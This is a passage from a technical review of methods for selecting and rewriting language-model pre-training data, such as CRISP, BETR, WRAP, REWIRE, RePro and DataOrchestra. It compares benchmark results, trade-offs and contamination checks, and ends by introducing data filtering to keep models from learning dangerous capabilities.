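For a developer choosing between curation and domain-specific data, the most useful test of CRISP used medical papers from PubMed. Grangier and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on PubMed text alone, on general web text and then PubMed, or on web text selected by CRISP and then PubMed. CRISP estimated the cluster shares from only 14 million tokens of PubMed. The table shows perplexity on held-out PubMed text (lower is better).

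| PubMed tokens available | PubMed only | General text, then PubMed | Selected text, then PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 25.73 | 6.34 | 5.11 |
| 100 million | 10.09 | 5.98 | 5.00 |
| 500 million | 6.64 | 5.38 | 4.83 |
| 2.5 billion | 5.08 | 4.79 | 4.63 |
| 7.5 billion | 4.47 | 4.47 | 4.44 |
| 26.7 billion | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4.20 |

With 14 million tokens of PubMed, selection gave a better result than ordinary pre-training with 500 million. A model trained only on PubMed needed about 2.5 billion tokens to do as well. Selection's advantage shrank as more PubMed tokens became available, and had almost disappeared at 7.5 billion. All the models had the same total training budget, and the team chose how much of it to use on PubMed. With 26.7 billion tokens available, the best choice was to use the whole budget on PubMed, so the three results in the last row are the same.

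The pattern was similar for Wikipedia and for the programming forum StackExchange. With 15 million tokens of StackExchange, selection lowered perplexity from 8.41 to 6.67. With 1.2 billion tokens, selection did slightly worse than ordinary pre-training, with a perplexity of 5.38 compared with 5.35.

These results support selection when a developer has millions of specialist tokens and adding specialist data when it has billions. But none of the models had PubMed mixed into its pre-training data from the start, which DatologyAI found works better than fine-tuning alone. So selection's advantage over the best way of adding specialist data is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The two approaches can also be combined, since every model trained on selected text was then trained on PubMed itself.

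Selection had a clearer advantage when the target was a set of exam questions. The team used half the questions in each benchmark as the target sample and tested the model on the other half. Fine-tuning a general model on the sample questions raised its MMLU score from 30.0% to 31.0% and did not improve its ARC-Easy score. Selecting pre-training text with the same questions raised MMLU to 33.4% and ARC-Easy from 58.4% to 71.2%. A few thousand questions contain few of the facts a model needs to answer new ones, but selection can use them to find web pages that contain those facts.

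### What the specialist gives up

The model trained on text selected for PubMed had lower perplexity than the general model on 97.3% of PubMed examples, but higher perplexity on 95.9% of examples from the general corpus (a table in the paper implies 93.9%). Selecting for PubMed therefore made the model worse on nearly all other web text, though these percentages don't measure how much worse.

The losses also appear in benchmark scores. The table shows scores for 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on text selected for different tests. On RewardBench, a model must tell correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems from incorrect ones, so guessing gives 50%.

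| Text selected for | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No task | 58.4 | 27.5 | 30.1 | 62.2 |
| ARC | 71.3 | 38.6 | 28.9 | 60.9 |
| MMLU | 63.4 | 28.7 | 33.4 | 65.2 |
| RewardBench | 42.4 | 23.4 | 26.4 | 70.1 |
| All three equally | 68.6 | 34.1 | 31.1 | 70.9 |

How much a model loses on other tasks depends on how narrow the target is. Selecting for MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, improved every score in the table. Selecting for RewardBench lowered the ARC-Easy score by 16 points, because RewardBench covers only mathematics and programming. Averaging the three targets' cluster shares produced a model that beat the general model on every test, but its gains on ARC and MMLU were smaller than those of the models dedicated to each.

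A specialist model can take much less compute to train than a general model of the same skill. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on text selected for ARC did better on both ARC tests than a general 6.7-billion-parameter model that took about 30 times as much compute to train. The larger model still did better on MMLU, scoring 34.4% compared with 28.9%.

Developers can also save compute by selecting text only for the end of training, because several specialist models can then start from one general model. When Grangier and colleagues trained on general text for the first 90% of a run and on text selected for MMLU for the rest, the model scored 32.9%, close to the 33.4% from selecting throughout. The most compute-intensive step in selection is embedding the whole corpus, which took 5,400 GPU-hours, but developers can reuse the embeddings for every new target.

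### Ranking documents by their likeness to benchmark questions

CRISP treats all passages in a cluster as equally useful. Benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), also from Apple, scores each document separately. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*.

BETR computes embeddings for the benchmark's training questions, with their answers, and for 10 million documents from the general corpus. It then ranks the documents by their similarity to each question and scores each document by its best rank for any question. A document that is very close to one question therefore scores higher than one that is moderately close to many. Comparing the whole corpus with every question would take too much compute, so the team trained FastText, the small classifier that Zhao and colleagues also used, to recognise the top 10%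 of the sample. They ran it on the whole corpus and, in most experiments, kept the highest-scoring 10% of tokens.

Scoring by the best match gave an average benchmark score of 62.2, compared with 58.2 when the team averaged over all the questions. This is likely because a benchmark such as MMLU covers many unrelated subjects, and few pages are relevant to most of them.

Mizrahi and colleagues trained more than 500 models on two large web collections, RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC. They targeted BETR at ten common benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA, and measured how much compute each selection method took to reach the same average score. Training on unfiltered text took 4.7 times as much compute as BETR on both collections. The DCLM filter took 1.8 times as much as BETR on RefinedWeb and 2.5 times as much on Nemotron-CC.

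The savings varied widely between benchmarks. On Nemotron-CC, training on unfiltered text took 10.4 times as much compute as training on documents selected by BETR to reach the same score on ARC-Easy, 5.2 times as much on MMLU, and only 1.8 times as much on WinoGrande, the pronoun test. The team suggests that selection helps most when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular documents, as science facts are, whereas a model can learn how pronouns work from almost any text.

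### How much text to keep

The best amount of text to keep grows with the training budget. Mizrahi and colleagues compared keeping the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC and fitted a formula for the best percentage:

F = 0.00004 · C^0.25

C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, about 6 × 10²¹ for a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens. The formula gives a best share of about 4% at 10²⁰ operations, 13% at 10²² and 22% at 10²³, doubling each time compute grows 16-fold. Small models seem to need the most relevant text, while larger ones can learn from more varied, less clean text.

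The exact percentages are less certain than the trend. The formula is based on models trained with at most about 6 × 10²¹ operations, so anything beyond that is an extrapolation. On RefinedWeb, the best share rose more slowly and reached only 10% at 10²³ operations. It also rose slowly when the team trained a model of fixed size for longer, which suggests that model size matters more than training length.

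These experiments assume that fresh text never runs out. But the top 10% of Nemotron-CC is only 630 billion tokens, and developers now train large models on more than 15 trillion. A 15-trillion-token run restricted to the top 10% would go through it about 24 times, so developers have a second reason to keep more of the data.

### A new ability or a better fit to the test

If a developer uses a benchmark's own questions to select training text, a higher score on that benchmark may only mean that the selected pages contain the answers. Mizrahi and colleagues found little sign of this. They selected text with the benchmarks' training questions, and using the test questions instead barely changed the average score (62.4 compared with 62.3). Removing passages that overlapped with the test questions lowered the average only from 62.5 to 62.3.

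The models also improved on related tests. When the team used BETR to select documents resembling only ARC-Easy, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 48.1% on MMLU, compared with 27.4% for one trained on unfiltered text. It had evidently learned school knowledge well beyond the questions in ARC-Easy. But its score on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA fell from 33.7% to 25.7%, and it became worse at guessing the last word of a story passage.

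To see how far the gains extend, the team tested larger runs of 1.4 trillion tokens on 39 other benchmarks, covering skills including reading comprehension, arithmetic and logic. They also made a version of BETR aimed at those 39 benchmarks instead of the ten common ones.

| Selection method | RefinedWeb: ten common benchmarks | RefinedWeb: 39 others | Nemotron-CC: ten common benchmarks | Nemotron-CC: 39 others |
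|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| DCLM filter | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| BETR, aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |
| BETR, aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |

On RefinedWeb, selecting documents that resemble the ten common benchmarks raised their average by 3.2 points but did not improve the average for the other 39. Among those 39, scores on symbolic problems such as arithmetic and logic fell from 22.5 to 20.8. On Nemotron-CC, targeting the same ten benchmarks did improve the others, but by less than the DCLM filter did.

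The DCLM filter may have had a slight, indirect advantage over BETR in this comparison. Its makers developed it by trying out different examples of good text and checking benchmark scores, and the 39 benchmarks come from the test suite they published. Such an advantage can't explain the tie with unfiltered text on RefinedWeb, because nobody had tuned that text to any benchmark.

Mizrahi and colleagues treat the result as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. The ten benchmarks look varied, and researchers often use their average to measure general ability. A developer who selects text to raise that average can no longer use it for that purpose. Researchers who adjust a filter until benchmark scores rise have the same problem, because they are also optimising for the benchmarks, though more slowly than with BETR.

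Aiming at many different tasks largely avoids the problem. The version aimed at the 39 benchmarks matched or beat the DCLM filter on the ten benchmarks it was not aimed at. Scores on those ten did not improve when the team went from one target benchmark to five, but they rose steadily from five to 39.

Part of the benefit may come more from the form of the selected text than from its subject. The team aimed BETR at whole datasets instead of benchmarks and measured the average score on the ten common benchmarks. Aiming it at code from GitHub or at scientific preprints gave lower scores (52.3 and 52.6) than using no filter (56.0). Aiming it at computer-generated mathematics questions gave 60.4, even though the ten benchmarks contain little mathematics. One possible explanation is that short questions with answers make BETR select pages that explain things directly, which would fit Wettig and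 colleagues' finding that a page's format matters as well as its topic.

The evidence suggests that selection builds real abilities, but only about as broad as the tasks in the target sample. That may be enough for a developer who wants a model for chemistry exams, but one who wants a good general model needs a broad set of targets and separate tests that weren't used in the selection.

### Comparing documents by the neurons they activate

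A newer method, from *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), compares how a language model processes documents instead of comparing their embeddings. It runs each document through an existing model and records the 20 or so neurons in each layer that respond most strongly. (A neuron here is one of the thousands of numbers that a layer computes.) It does the same for the target examples and calculates the share of them for which each neuron is recorded. A document's score is the average of these shares over its own recorded neurons. For example, if a document had only two recorded neurons, one also recorded for 80% of the target examples and the other for 40%, its score would be 0.6.

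The ByteDance team trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens selected from a pool of 150 billion. They selected a dataset and trained a separate model for each of six benchmarks. The average score was 44.9% with randomly selected text, 47.4% with the FineWeb-Edu filter, 48.8% with BETR and 49.8% with the neuron method. The neuron method's score fell to 45.7% when it used neurons from only the last layer instead of every layer.

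All these scores come from the benchmarks that the team selected for, so we can't tell from them whether the neuron method avoids the losses that BETR caused elsewhere. When the team selected for all six benchmarks at once, the neuron method averaged 48.5%, while BETR fell to 44.4%, slightly below the score for random text. They did this by selecting a sixth of the data for each benchmark and combining the selections without removing duplicates. BETR did well when Mizrahi and colleagues ranked documents for all their benchmarks together, so its low score here probably reflects how the team combined the data.

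The team argues that the method works because it finds the neurons behind each ability. When they switched off the recorded neurons, 0.12% of the total, the existing model's average score fell from 60.6% to 37.1%. Switching off the same number at random lowered the score by only 0.2 points. This shows that the neurons are important, but not that they are specific to a task. In another test, the team switched off fewer than 30 neurons that responded differently to HellaSwag than to random text. The HellaSwag score fell by 14.0 points, but the TriviaQA score fell by 34.3.

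Recording the neurons for 150 billion tokens took 192 GPU-hours. At that rate, the corpus used for CRISP would take about 44,000 GPU-hours, roughly eight times as many as computing its embeddings. As with CRISP, the developer has to do this only once and can then select text for any number of targets.

### Extracting a whole domain from the web

A developer who wants a model for an entire field may not have a sample that represents it. In *CORTEX*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026) sorted web pages by topic instead. They started with 73 million Chinese documents from Common Crawl. Three large language models scored a sample for qualities such as accuracy and reasoning, and a small model learned to imitate their scores. The team kept the best fifth of the documents, removed weak sentences, and sorted the remaining 24 billion tokens into 403 topics. A developer can then select one topic, alone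 or with its closest neighbours, which CORTEX finds by comparing keywords.

The team tested this on finance by continuing to pre-train four open models on the finance pages that were unlikely to go out of date. They then repeated the process with ten neighbouring topics added, such as law, real estate and corporate management. They tested the models on a Chinese finance benchmark with six parts, one of which is calculation.

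| Model | Average: before | Average: finance | Average: finance and neighbours | Calculation: before | Calculation: finance | Calculation: finance and neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 19.5 | 22.8 | 25.2 | 15.9 | 23.2 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 33.1 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 39.4 | 50.8 | 52.1 | 48.9 | 47.9 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 13.9 | 29.5 | 31.2 | 5.4 | 25.6 | 28.9 |

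The average rose for every model, and adding the neighbouring topics raised it further, but it is unclear how much of this came from learning about finance. Before the extra training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored lower than the 3-billion one, and Llama scored lower than the smallest Qwen model. These low scores may mean the models had trouble with the form of the questions or, in Llama's case, with Chinese. Training on any good Chinese text might have fixed part of that, but Gan and colleagues did not test this. The neighbouring topics also added text, so the second improvement could come from the amount of data as well as its subject.

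The 3-billion-parameter model lost 12.3 points on calculation after training on finance pages, and 18.8 after training on the neighbouring topics as well. Its average score still rose because it improved at explaining and analysing. Web pages about finance probably contain much more explanation than arithmetic, and the team did not mix general text back into the training data to limit forgetting. The loss is not inevitable, since the 7-billion-parameter model started with a similar calculation score and hardly changed.

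## Rewriting existing documents into other forms

Selection can only find pages already written in a useful form, while rewriting can turn other pages into questions and answers, tables, tutorials or worked problems. Most teams remove the worst rewrites with a quality filter and mix the rest with original text, often in equal amounts.

Suppose a household website has this (invented) page:

> Home > Tips > Kitchen. so my kettle was full of white crud, limescale i think?? put in 250 ml vinegar + same of water, left it an hour, all gone!! rinse it twice or your tea tastes awful lol. SHARE THIS (3 comments)

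A model prompted for questions and answers might produce this:

> How can you remove limescale from a kettle? Fill it with equal parts vinegar and water, such as 250 ml of each. Leave it for an hour, then empty it and rinse it twice. Why does this work? Limescale is mostly calcium carbonate, which dissolves in the acetic acid in vinegar.

The rewrite removes the menu and the share button and makes the instructions easier to follow. But it also omits the reason for rinsing twice, and its last sentence adds chemistry that wasn't on the original page. If a model trained on such rewrites scores higher on a benchmark, the cause could be the cleaning, the new form or the added knowledge.

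### WRAP, Nemotron-CC and REWIRE

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, introduced WRAP, a method in which a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote passages from C4, a noisy web corpus, in four styles: language simple enough for a toddler, prose like Wikipedia's, terse and difficult language, and questions and answers. They limited passages to 300 tokens because the model often lost information from longer ones. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on equal parts of original text and question-and-answer rewrites averaged 49.4% on eight tests of general understanding. One trained on the same original pages alone averaged 47.4%, and doubling the number of original pages did not help (47.3%). Cruder changes to the text, such as swapping in synonyms or deleting random words, worked much worse than rewriting.

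Nvidia applied the idea on a much larger scale in Nemotron-CC and chose prompts based on page quality. It paraphrased low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia, and it used high-quality pages to produce questions and answers or extracted their facts.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, focused on pages that quality filters normally discard. Their method, REWIRE, gives each page to a 70-billion-parameter model as a rough draft. The model identifies the page's purpose, plans an improvement and writes a new version. The team kept the 10% of rewrites that a classifier scored highest, and about 82% of those came from pages that the usual filter would have rejected.

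A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the best original text averaged 42.0 across 22 tasks, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. Adding an equal amount of rewritten text raised the average to 44.5, while adding the same amount of fresh, filtered web text raised it only to 42.5. The difference was larger on MMLU, where rewritten text raised the score from 32.6% to 44.7% and more web text raised it to 35.6%. Smaller models gained less from rewritten text, with average gains of 1.0 point at 1 billion parameters and 1.3 at 3 billion.

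### Which forms improve which abilities

WRAP, Nemotron-CC and REWIRE differ in their prompts, rewriting models and source pages, so readers can't tell from their published results which of these matters most. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared them under the same conditions. The team, mostly at Hugging Face, trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original. By default, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model did the rewriting, and both halves came from FineWeb-HQ, the pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rates 4 or 5 out of 5 for educational value.

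Averaged over 12 benchmarks, a model trained on DCLM, the strongest existing corpus tested, scored 13.77. These scores are not ordinary percentages, since the DCLM model scored 9.25 on HellaSwag, where guessing gets a quarter of the answers right. Four new formats beat DCLM: mathematics problems with solutions (15.31), a table followed by a question (14.83), lists of frequently asked questions (14.45), and tutorials (14.30). Of Nvidia's five prompts, only the one for varied questions and answers beat DCLM, at 14.58. "Extract Knowledge", which restates a page's facts in textbook prose, scored lowest, at 11.81.

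DCLM is a demanding baseline, but the team rewrote text from FineWeb-HQ. A model trained on FineWeb-HQ alone scored 11.82. Even a plain Wikipedia-style paraphrase improved on that by 1.3 points, and of the 12 prompts, only "Extract Knowledge" produced no gain.

The next table gives results for individual benchmarks. The last four columns are for models trained on half original and half rewritten text.

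| Benchmark | DCLM | FineWeb-HQ | Mathematics | Table | FAQ | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 15.26 | 17.31 | 20.73 | 22.76 | 21.57 | 21.34 |
| MMLU (school and university knowledge) | 12.78 | 12.15 | 14.37 | 14.66 | 14.22 | 14.11 |
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 42.56 | 34.54 | 53.81 | 47.37 | 50.20 | 45.49 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 16.55 | 12.33 | 16.04 | 14.64 | 16.50 | 17.98 |
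| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 10.87 | 10.85 | 12.36 | 11.24 | 10.85 | 10.54 |
| WikiTableQuestions (reading tables) | 19.31 | 15.01 | 20.30 | 21.61 | 16.80 | 17.29 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 9.25 | 7.51 | 7.68 | 7.38 | 7.70 | 7.71 |
| PIQA (practical common sense) | 7.42 | 5.73 | 6.11 | 5.94 | 6.09 | 6.07 |

Every format improved school knowledge and the ability to find answers in a passage. Other gains depended on the format. Mathematics problems helped most with arithmetic, and tables helped most with reading tables. FAQs and tutorials left arithmetic about the same or slightly worse, and models trained on them scored below DCLM on tables. Some of the gain on SQuAD may come from practice with the form of the test, since three of the four formats contain questions with answers.

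All four formats scored below DCLM on HellaSwag and PIQA. This may be due to the choice of source pages rather than the trade-off between specialised knowledge and common sense that Niklaus and colleagues describe. FineWeb-HQ had almost the same low scores before any rewriting, and Wettig and colleagues had already found that choosing pages for their educational value weakens common sense. When Niklaus and colleagues kept the rewritten tutorials but used DCLM for the original half, HellaSwag rose to 8.87 and PIQA to 7.28, while ARC stayed high at 20.34.

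### Choosing a rewriting model

A larger rewriter did not produce better training data on average. With the mathematics prompt, the trained model scored 13.80 when the Gemma 3 rewriter had 270 million parameters, 15.31 when it had 1 billion and 14.76 when it had 27 billion. The pattern was similar for a larger trained model with 6.2 billion parameters, which scored 16.85 with the 1-billion-parameter rewriter and 16.69 with the 27-billion-parameter one.

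But individual abilities changed in opposite directions, which the average doesn't show. Replacing the 1-billion-parameter rewriter with the 27-billion one raised the GSM8K score from 12.36 to 14.30 but lowered the SQuAD score from 53.81 to 42.08. A developer who mainly wants better arithmetic should therefore consider the larger rewriter. REWIRE's more complicated prompt also worked better with a somewhat larger model, scoring 14.58 with 4 billion parameters and about 13.7 with 1 billion.

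The choice of model family mattered more than size. Averaged over the four new formats, data from SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) scored 16.55, while data from five other families of similar size scored between 14.49 and 15.54. When SmolLM2 wrote mathematics problems, almost a quarter of its outputs contained no digits, and only 57% of its equations were correct. Qwen 3 followed the instructions almost perfectly and got 79% of its equations right, but its data gave the lowest score of the six.

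Niklaus and colleagues blame repetition, which they call template collapse. Of 10,000 problems that Qwen 3 wrote, 7,619 opened with the same ten characters, and the full set had only 40 different openings, compared with 1,897 for SmolLM2. The other families don't fit this explanation well. Gemma 3 had almost as many different openings as SmolLM2 but scored only 14.72, while Falcon 3 had just 476 and came second. SmolLM2 may also have done better because its developers had fine-tuned it on rewriting tasks.

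The team used SmolLM2 to build FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens in the four formats. Generating it took about 14,700 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 352,000 for REWIRE's 400 billion tokens. The table-format part, mixed with FineWeb-HQ, scored 17.18.

### Training a rewriter to be faithful

If experience with rewriting matters more than size, a developer can train a small model specifically for the job. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *RePro*, did this with reinforcement learning, starting from models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each rewrite earned a reward:

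r = 3·(Q_new − Q_old) + M + S + K

Another model scores the page's quality from 1 to 5 before rewriting (Q_old) and after (Q_new). M is 1 if the meaning stays close enough to the original, S is 1 if the text keeps its structure, and K is 1 if the text is at most 1.25 times as long as the original; otherwise, each is 0. A rewrite that raises quality from 3 to 5 but fails all three checks earns 6 points, the same as one that raises it from 3 to 4 and passes them all.

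The faithfulness terms were important. On a scale like the one used for REWIRE, a model with 400 million parameters scored 19.0 with original text alone and 21.7 with RePro's rewrites added. When Yu and Xiong trained the rewriter for quality only, the score was 19.5, and the rewrites drifted from the originals in meaning and structure. The full method preserved 95% of the key points in a sample of 30,000 pages and did better than REWIRE at every model size they tested. With 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were 35.4 for original text, 35.6 with REWIRE and 36.7 with RePro's smaller rewriter.

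Rewriting takes compute that a developer could instead spend on a longer training run. To test this, Yu and Xiong trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on four times as many tokens of original text, which used as much compute as rewriting and training together. It scored 27.9, compared with 29.7 for RePro. However, the longer run was a weak baseline, because it included lower-ranked pages and scored below the ordinary run on the best pages (28.6).

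### Why models still need original text

Rewriting every page in full is wasteful, because some need only their menus removed and others are fine as they are. In *DataOrchestra*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to choose how to treat each passage: drop it, leave it alone, delete some lines, repair the formatting and grammar, or add explanations. For repairs and explanations, the model also writes a specific instruction for the 4-billion-parameter model that does the rewriting. To create training examples, the researchers had a larger model propose treatments, carried them out, and removed any step that damaged the text or barely changed it.

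The experiment compared DataOrchestra with methods that rewrite everything. Each model was trained only on the processed text. REWIRE's prompting approach was used with the same 4-billion-parameter rewriter, not the original 70-billion-parameter one. The table shows accuracy for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 30 billion tokens. RACE consists of reading-comprehension questions from school exams.

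| Training text | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | HellaSwag | RACE | PIQA | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.5 | 27.8 | 29.7 | 52.6 | 32.7 | 72.3 | 44.8 |
| RePro | 49.3 | 27.5 | 30.7 | 47.4 | 32.1 | 70.8 | 43.3 |
| REWIRE | 54.1 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 46.3 | 31.9 | 69.3 | 45.0 |
| DataOrchestra | 58.7 | 34.0 | 32.2 | 56.0 | 34.8 | 73.7 | 47.7 |

Full rewriting mostly improved scores on ARC and MMLU, although RePro lowered the ARC score slightly at this size. Full rewriting also often lowered scores on HellaSwag, RACE and PIQA. With REWIRE, the drop on HellaSwag grew with model size, from 0.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 2.4 at 1.5 billion and 6.3 at 7 billion. A pilot with a small model could therefore miss most of the drop that would occur in a larger one.

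Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the losses. Text from a single model is less varied than web text and lacks its natural flow, and turning prose into a structured format can separate steps of reasoning that the author had connected. Other measurements support the point about variety. Nguyen and colleagues counted distinct pairs of neighbouring words in equal amounts of text and found the most in original pages, followed by REWIRE's rewrites and then Nemotron-CC's. Maini and colleagues found that models trained only on rewrites became much worse at predicting some kinds of real text, such as forum posts with unusual characters.

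One remedy is to mix original text back in, but the result depends on which original text is used. Huang and colleagues tried this with 0.5-billion-parameter models, using equal amounts of original text and REWIRE's rewrites.

| Training text | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | RACE | PIQA | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 39.4 | 35.0 | 28.4 | 65.7 | 37.6 |
| REWIRE only | 42.9 | 34.3 | 25.6 | 63.9 | 38.3 |
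| REWIRE and random original text | 41.9 | 35.5 | 28.5 | 65.5 | 38.1 |
| REWIRE and original text, both filtered | 46.5 | 34.5 | 28.2 | 64.6 | 39.3 |

Adding random original pages restored the lost abilities but reduced the gain on ARC-Easy. Filtering both halves with the DCLM classifier produced the best average, mainly by raising the ARC-Easy score, but left the HellaSwag score almost as low as before. The comparison did not include a model trained only on filtered original text, so some of that gain may come from filtering alone.

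Mixing in filtered original text helped DataOrchestra less, raising its average score only from 40.0 to 40.1, because DataOrchestra already leaves many good passages unchanged. Niklaus and colleagues also found that the exact proportion of rewritten text isn't critical. The average score was 15.1 when 10% of the tokens were rewritten, 16.4 at 50%, and between 16.7 and 16.8 from 60% to 90%. The best share varied by format, with scores for FAQs and tutorials levelling off at a lower share than those for mathematics and tables.

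RePro did poorly in these experiments, although Yu and Xiong found that its rewrites alone were better than original text alone. The results may differ because Yu and Xiong kept only the highest-scoring tenth of each kind of text, while Huang and colleagues trained on all the rewrites. Faithfully rewriting a page that has no useful content doesn't add any, so RePro probably depends on a filter to remove such pages.

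Choosing a treatment for each passage doesn't prevent every mistake. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a model told to delete stray "ADD COMMENT" lines from a travel page deleted the descriptions of the places too. In another, the rewriter removed the amino-acid sequence while tidying a database entry about a human enzyme, though the sequence was the most specific information on the page.

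### Good and poor source text

In REWIRE, Nguyen and colleagues scored 10,000 pages before and after rewriting and found a rank correlation of only 0.18 between the two scores. This is weak evidence that the quality of the source hardly matters, because their classifiers score pages mostly on whether the style is clear and explanatory, and the rewriter can give any page that style. Two rewrites can score equally well even if one contains much less information.

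Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026), in *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, tested how the quality of source text affects models trained on its rewrites. They took 10 billion tokens of Portuguese web text with high scores for educational or scientific content and 10 billion with low scores. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote each set in WRAP's four styles. They then continued pre-training two models trained mostly on English, using either the original text repeated several times or the original text plus its rewrites.

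The next table shows each model's best average on 44 Portuguese tasks, along with corresponding results from Niklaus and colleagues for pages rewritten as tutorials. In those runs, the original and rewritten halves had the same quality. The two studies use different scales, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

| Study and model size | Source text | Original only | With rewrites | Change |
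|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, 7B | Good | 38.5 | 41.0 | +2.5 |
| Portuguese, 7B | Poor | 35.2 | 35.8 | +0.6 |
| Portuguese, 1.1B | Good | 13.7 | 15.1 | +1.4 |
| Portuguese, 1.1B | Poor | 15.1 | 13.8 | −1.3 |
| Niklaus and colleagues, 1.2B | Good | 11.8 | 14.3 | +2.5 |
| Niklaus and colleagues, 1.2B | Poor | 8.8 | 9.6 | +0.8 |

In both studies, rewriting helped good text more than poor text. Almeida and colleagues conclude that rewriting multiplies the quality already present, at least for the larger model. Their runs with rewrites also had about four times as much distinct text, which could account for part of the gain. They argue that extra variety alone should have helped good and poor text about equally. That argument isn't conclusive, because variety may help more when the text is good, and they ran each experiment only once.

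Even when the original pages were good, adding rewrites of them lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's general knowledge score from 48.2 to 44.8, perhaps because the rewriter distorted some facts.

Low-quality pages can still be useful alongside high-quality ones. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of FineWeb-HQ with rewritten low-quality pages, the average score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. They did not report results for the same mixture without rewriting, which might also have helped, since the low-quality pages already had a higher HellaSwag score than FineWeb-HQ. If a developer can rewrite only part of a corpus, the evidence favors starting with the high-quality pages.

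### Rewriting within one domain

Rewriting can also improve a specialised dataset without changing its share of the mixture, as Zhao and colleagues did for mathematics by selection.

SwallowCode and SwallowMath, both from 2025, are the best-known examples. They contain code and mathematics text that a model rewrote using prompts designed for each. One prompt, for instance, asked the model to make programs more readable by following a published style guide. The datasets are small by pre-training standards, ranging from 2.3 billion to 16.1 billion tokens according to Nguyen and colleagues. Almeida and colleagues report that training on the datasets brought large gains in reasoning and programming under a fixed token budget.

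General-purpose rewriting is less reliable in a technical field. Huang and colleagues continued pre-training a 3-billion-parameter model on two mathematics corpora and tested it on nine science and mathematics benchmarks. With OpenWebMath, the average score was 16.0 for the original text, 16.0 for RePro, 16.1 for REWIRE and 17.1 for DataOrchestra. With MegaMath, RePro and REWIRE both did slightly worse than the original text, while DataOrchestra raised the average from 16.7 to 17.3. Most of DataOrchestra's gain on both corpora came from multiple-choice science questions. GSM8K scores barely changed, and MATH scores rose with one corpus and fell with the other.

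### How much comes from the rewriter's own knowledge

The rewriting model added the chemistry in the kettle example. If additions like this cause most of the gains, rewriting is partly a form of distillation, in which one model learns from the output of another. Rewriting would then be of little help to a developer whose new model will know more than any available rewriter. If the gains come from the new form instead, a rewriter that knows very little could be enough.

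Maini and colleagues argue that rewriting cannot add new knowledge and only helps a model learn faster. They compared embeddings of pages before and after rewriting and found that the meaning stayed close. But that measure would hardly change if the rewriter corrected one date or added one sentence. Their largest gain was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The score rose from 34.1% with original text to 44.0% with rewrites alone. They suggest that the rewriter may have corrected misconceptions, and those corrections would be knowledge from the rewriter.

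REWIRE explicitly lets the model add content to the pages it rewrites. Nguyen and colleagues note that when a page is short or just a list of products, the model mostly writes new content. Huang and colleagues found that REWIRE's method lost information and added false statements more often than RePro or DataOrchestra, yet sometimes did better on tests of knowledge. Yu and Xiong saw a similar advantage when a 30-billion-parameter model wrote questions and answers about good pages. The world knowledge score rose to 23.0, compared with 21.2 for RePro and 20.1 for the original text. They attribute much of this gain to what the larger model already knew, but practice with the question-and-answer format could also explain it.

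The best evidence that form matters more than the facts a rewriter adds comes from experiments on rewriter size. A 27-billion-parameter model contains far more knowledge than a 1-billion-parameter one, but using it as the rewriter raised the ARC score only from 20.73 to 20.81 and the MMLU score from 14.37 to 14.82. Maini and colleagues likewise found that a rewriter with 1.8 billion parameters did about as well as one with 7 billion. These results are limited because a mathematics problem leaves little room for extra facts, and a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 21 billion tokens may be unable to learn rare facts.

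The rewriting model may also have seen the benchmarks during its own training and could pass on their answers. To check for this, Niklaus and colleagues counted documents that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question. They found 735 per billion tokens in the rewritten text and 841 in the source. This rules out widespread copying, but the check would miss answers restated in different words.

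A control with two sets of facts would separate the effect of the rewritten form from the effect of knowledge the rewriter adds. One set would be invented, like Gu and colleagues' biographies, and planted in the source pages before rewriting. These facts cannot have been in the rewriter's training data, so if the new model learns them better from rewritten pages than from the originals, the form must be responsible. The other set would be real facts that appear nowhere in the source pages. If rewriting improves the new model's performance on those, the knowledge must have come from the rewriter. A simpler test is to delete from the rewritten pages every statement that the source page doesn't support, train again on the same number of tokens, and see how much of the gain remains.

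## Removing text so that a capability is not learned

Developers use the methods described so far to strengthen abilities. They can also filter a corpus so that a model never learns something, such as facts that would help someone build a biological weapon.

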